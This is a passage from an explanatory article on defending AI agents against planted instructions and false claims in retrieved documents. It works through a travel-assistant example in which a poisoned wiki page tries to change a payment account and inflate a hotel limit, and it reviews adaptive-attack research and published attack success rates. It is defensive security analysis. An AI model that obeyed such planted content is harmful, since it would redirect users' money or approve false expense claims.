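Cordon-MAS, a design that Mohanty and colleagues describe, applies a similar separation to question answering. One agent turns documents into a list of claims, and another compares claims from different sources. The model that writes the answer sees only the claims that pass this comparison, so persuasive wording in the documents never reaches it. Each question needs three or four model calls in sequence, and a false claim can still pass if no other source contradicts it.

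The travel assistant shows why these restrictions work better against planted instructions than against planted claims. Suppose the employee's hotel cost 400 francs a night and an attacker has added two lines to the wiki.

| Control | Line telling the assistant to use another payment account | Line giving the Zurich limit as 500 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan written before retrieval | The plan has no step for changing the account, so the line has no effect | The plan includes looking up the limit, so the false figure enters the calculation |
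| Origin tracking | A rule that accepts account numbers only from payroll records blocks the change | A rule can help only if it names a trustworthy source for the limit |
| Approval by a person | The employee sees an unfamiliar account number | The employee sees a claim below the apparent limit |

A planted instruction usually directs the agent to do something the user didn't request, and software can detect that without judging whether any statement is true. This check misses a false hotel limit, which passes through a step the user did request. The CaMeL paper acknowledges the same gap, since the system doesn't stop an attack that only makes a summary misleading.

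Origin tracking can narrow the gap. If only the finance department can edit Schedule C, a rule could require the assistant to take hotel limits from that page alone. An attacker would then have to alter that page. In open web research, a company can rarely name the one correct source in advance, and a record of origin identifies only who published a claim.

Approval is most useful when the reviewer has information the agent lacks. A finance clerk who knows the real limit would reject the claim for 400 francs, but an employee who sees only the assistant's explanation might approve it. Asking for approval of every search would train people to click through the requests, so it makes sense to require approval only for consequential steps such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

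### Attackers who adapt and developers' own tests

Published success rates for defences are often based on attacks that existed before the defence did. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against planted instructions and against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

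Some defences do not fail in this way. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* reports attack success rates of about 0.1 when attackers disguised their passages to avoid RAGDefender. Dekel and colleagues found that sparse attention still did better than standard attention when the attacker could revise a document after seeing the system's response. Each defence's developers designed the attacks used to test it, so an independent attacker might find a better one. RobustRAG's certificate avoids this uncertainty, but only while the number of corrupted passages stays within its limit.

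Model developers also test resistance to planted instructions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 when it operated a web browser with additional safeguards, and cautioned that this was still a meaningful risk. On a separate benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt against the same model succeeded about one time in 20, but at least one of ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. These figures do not cover the models Anthropic has released since, or those of its competitors. Neither test measured resistance to planted claims.
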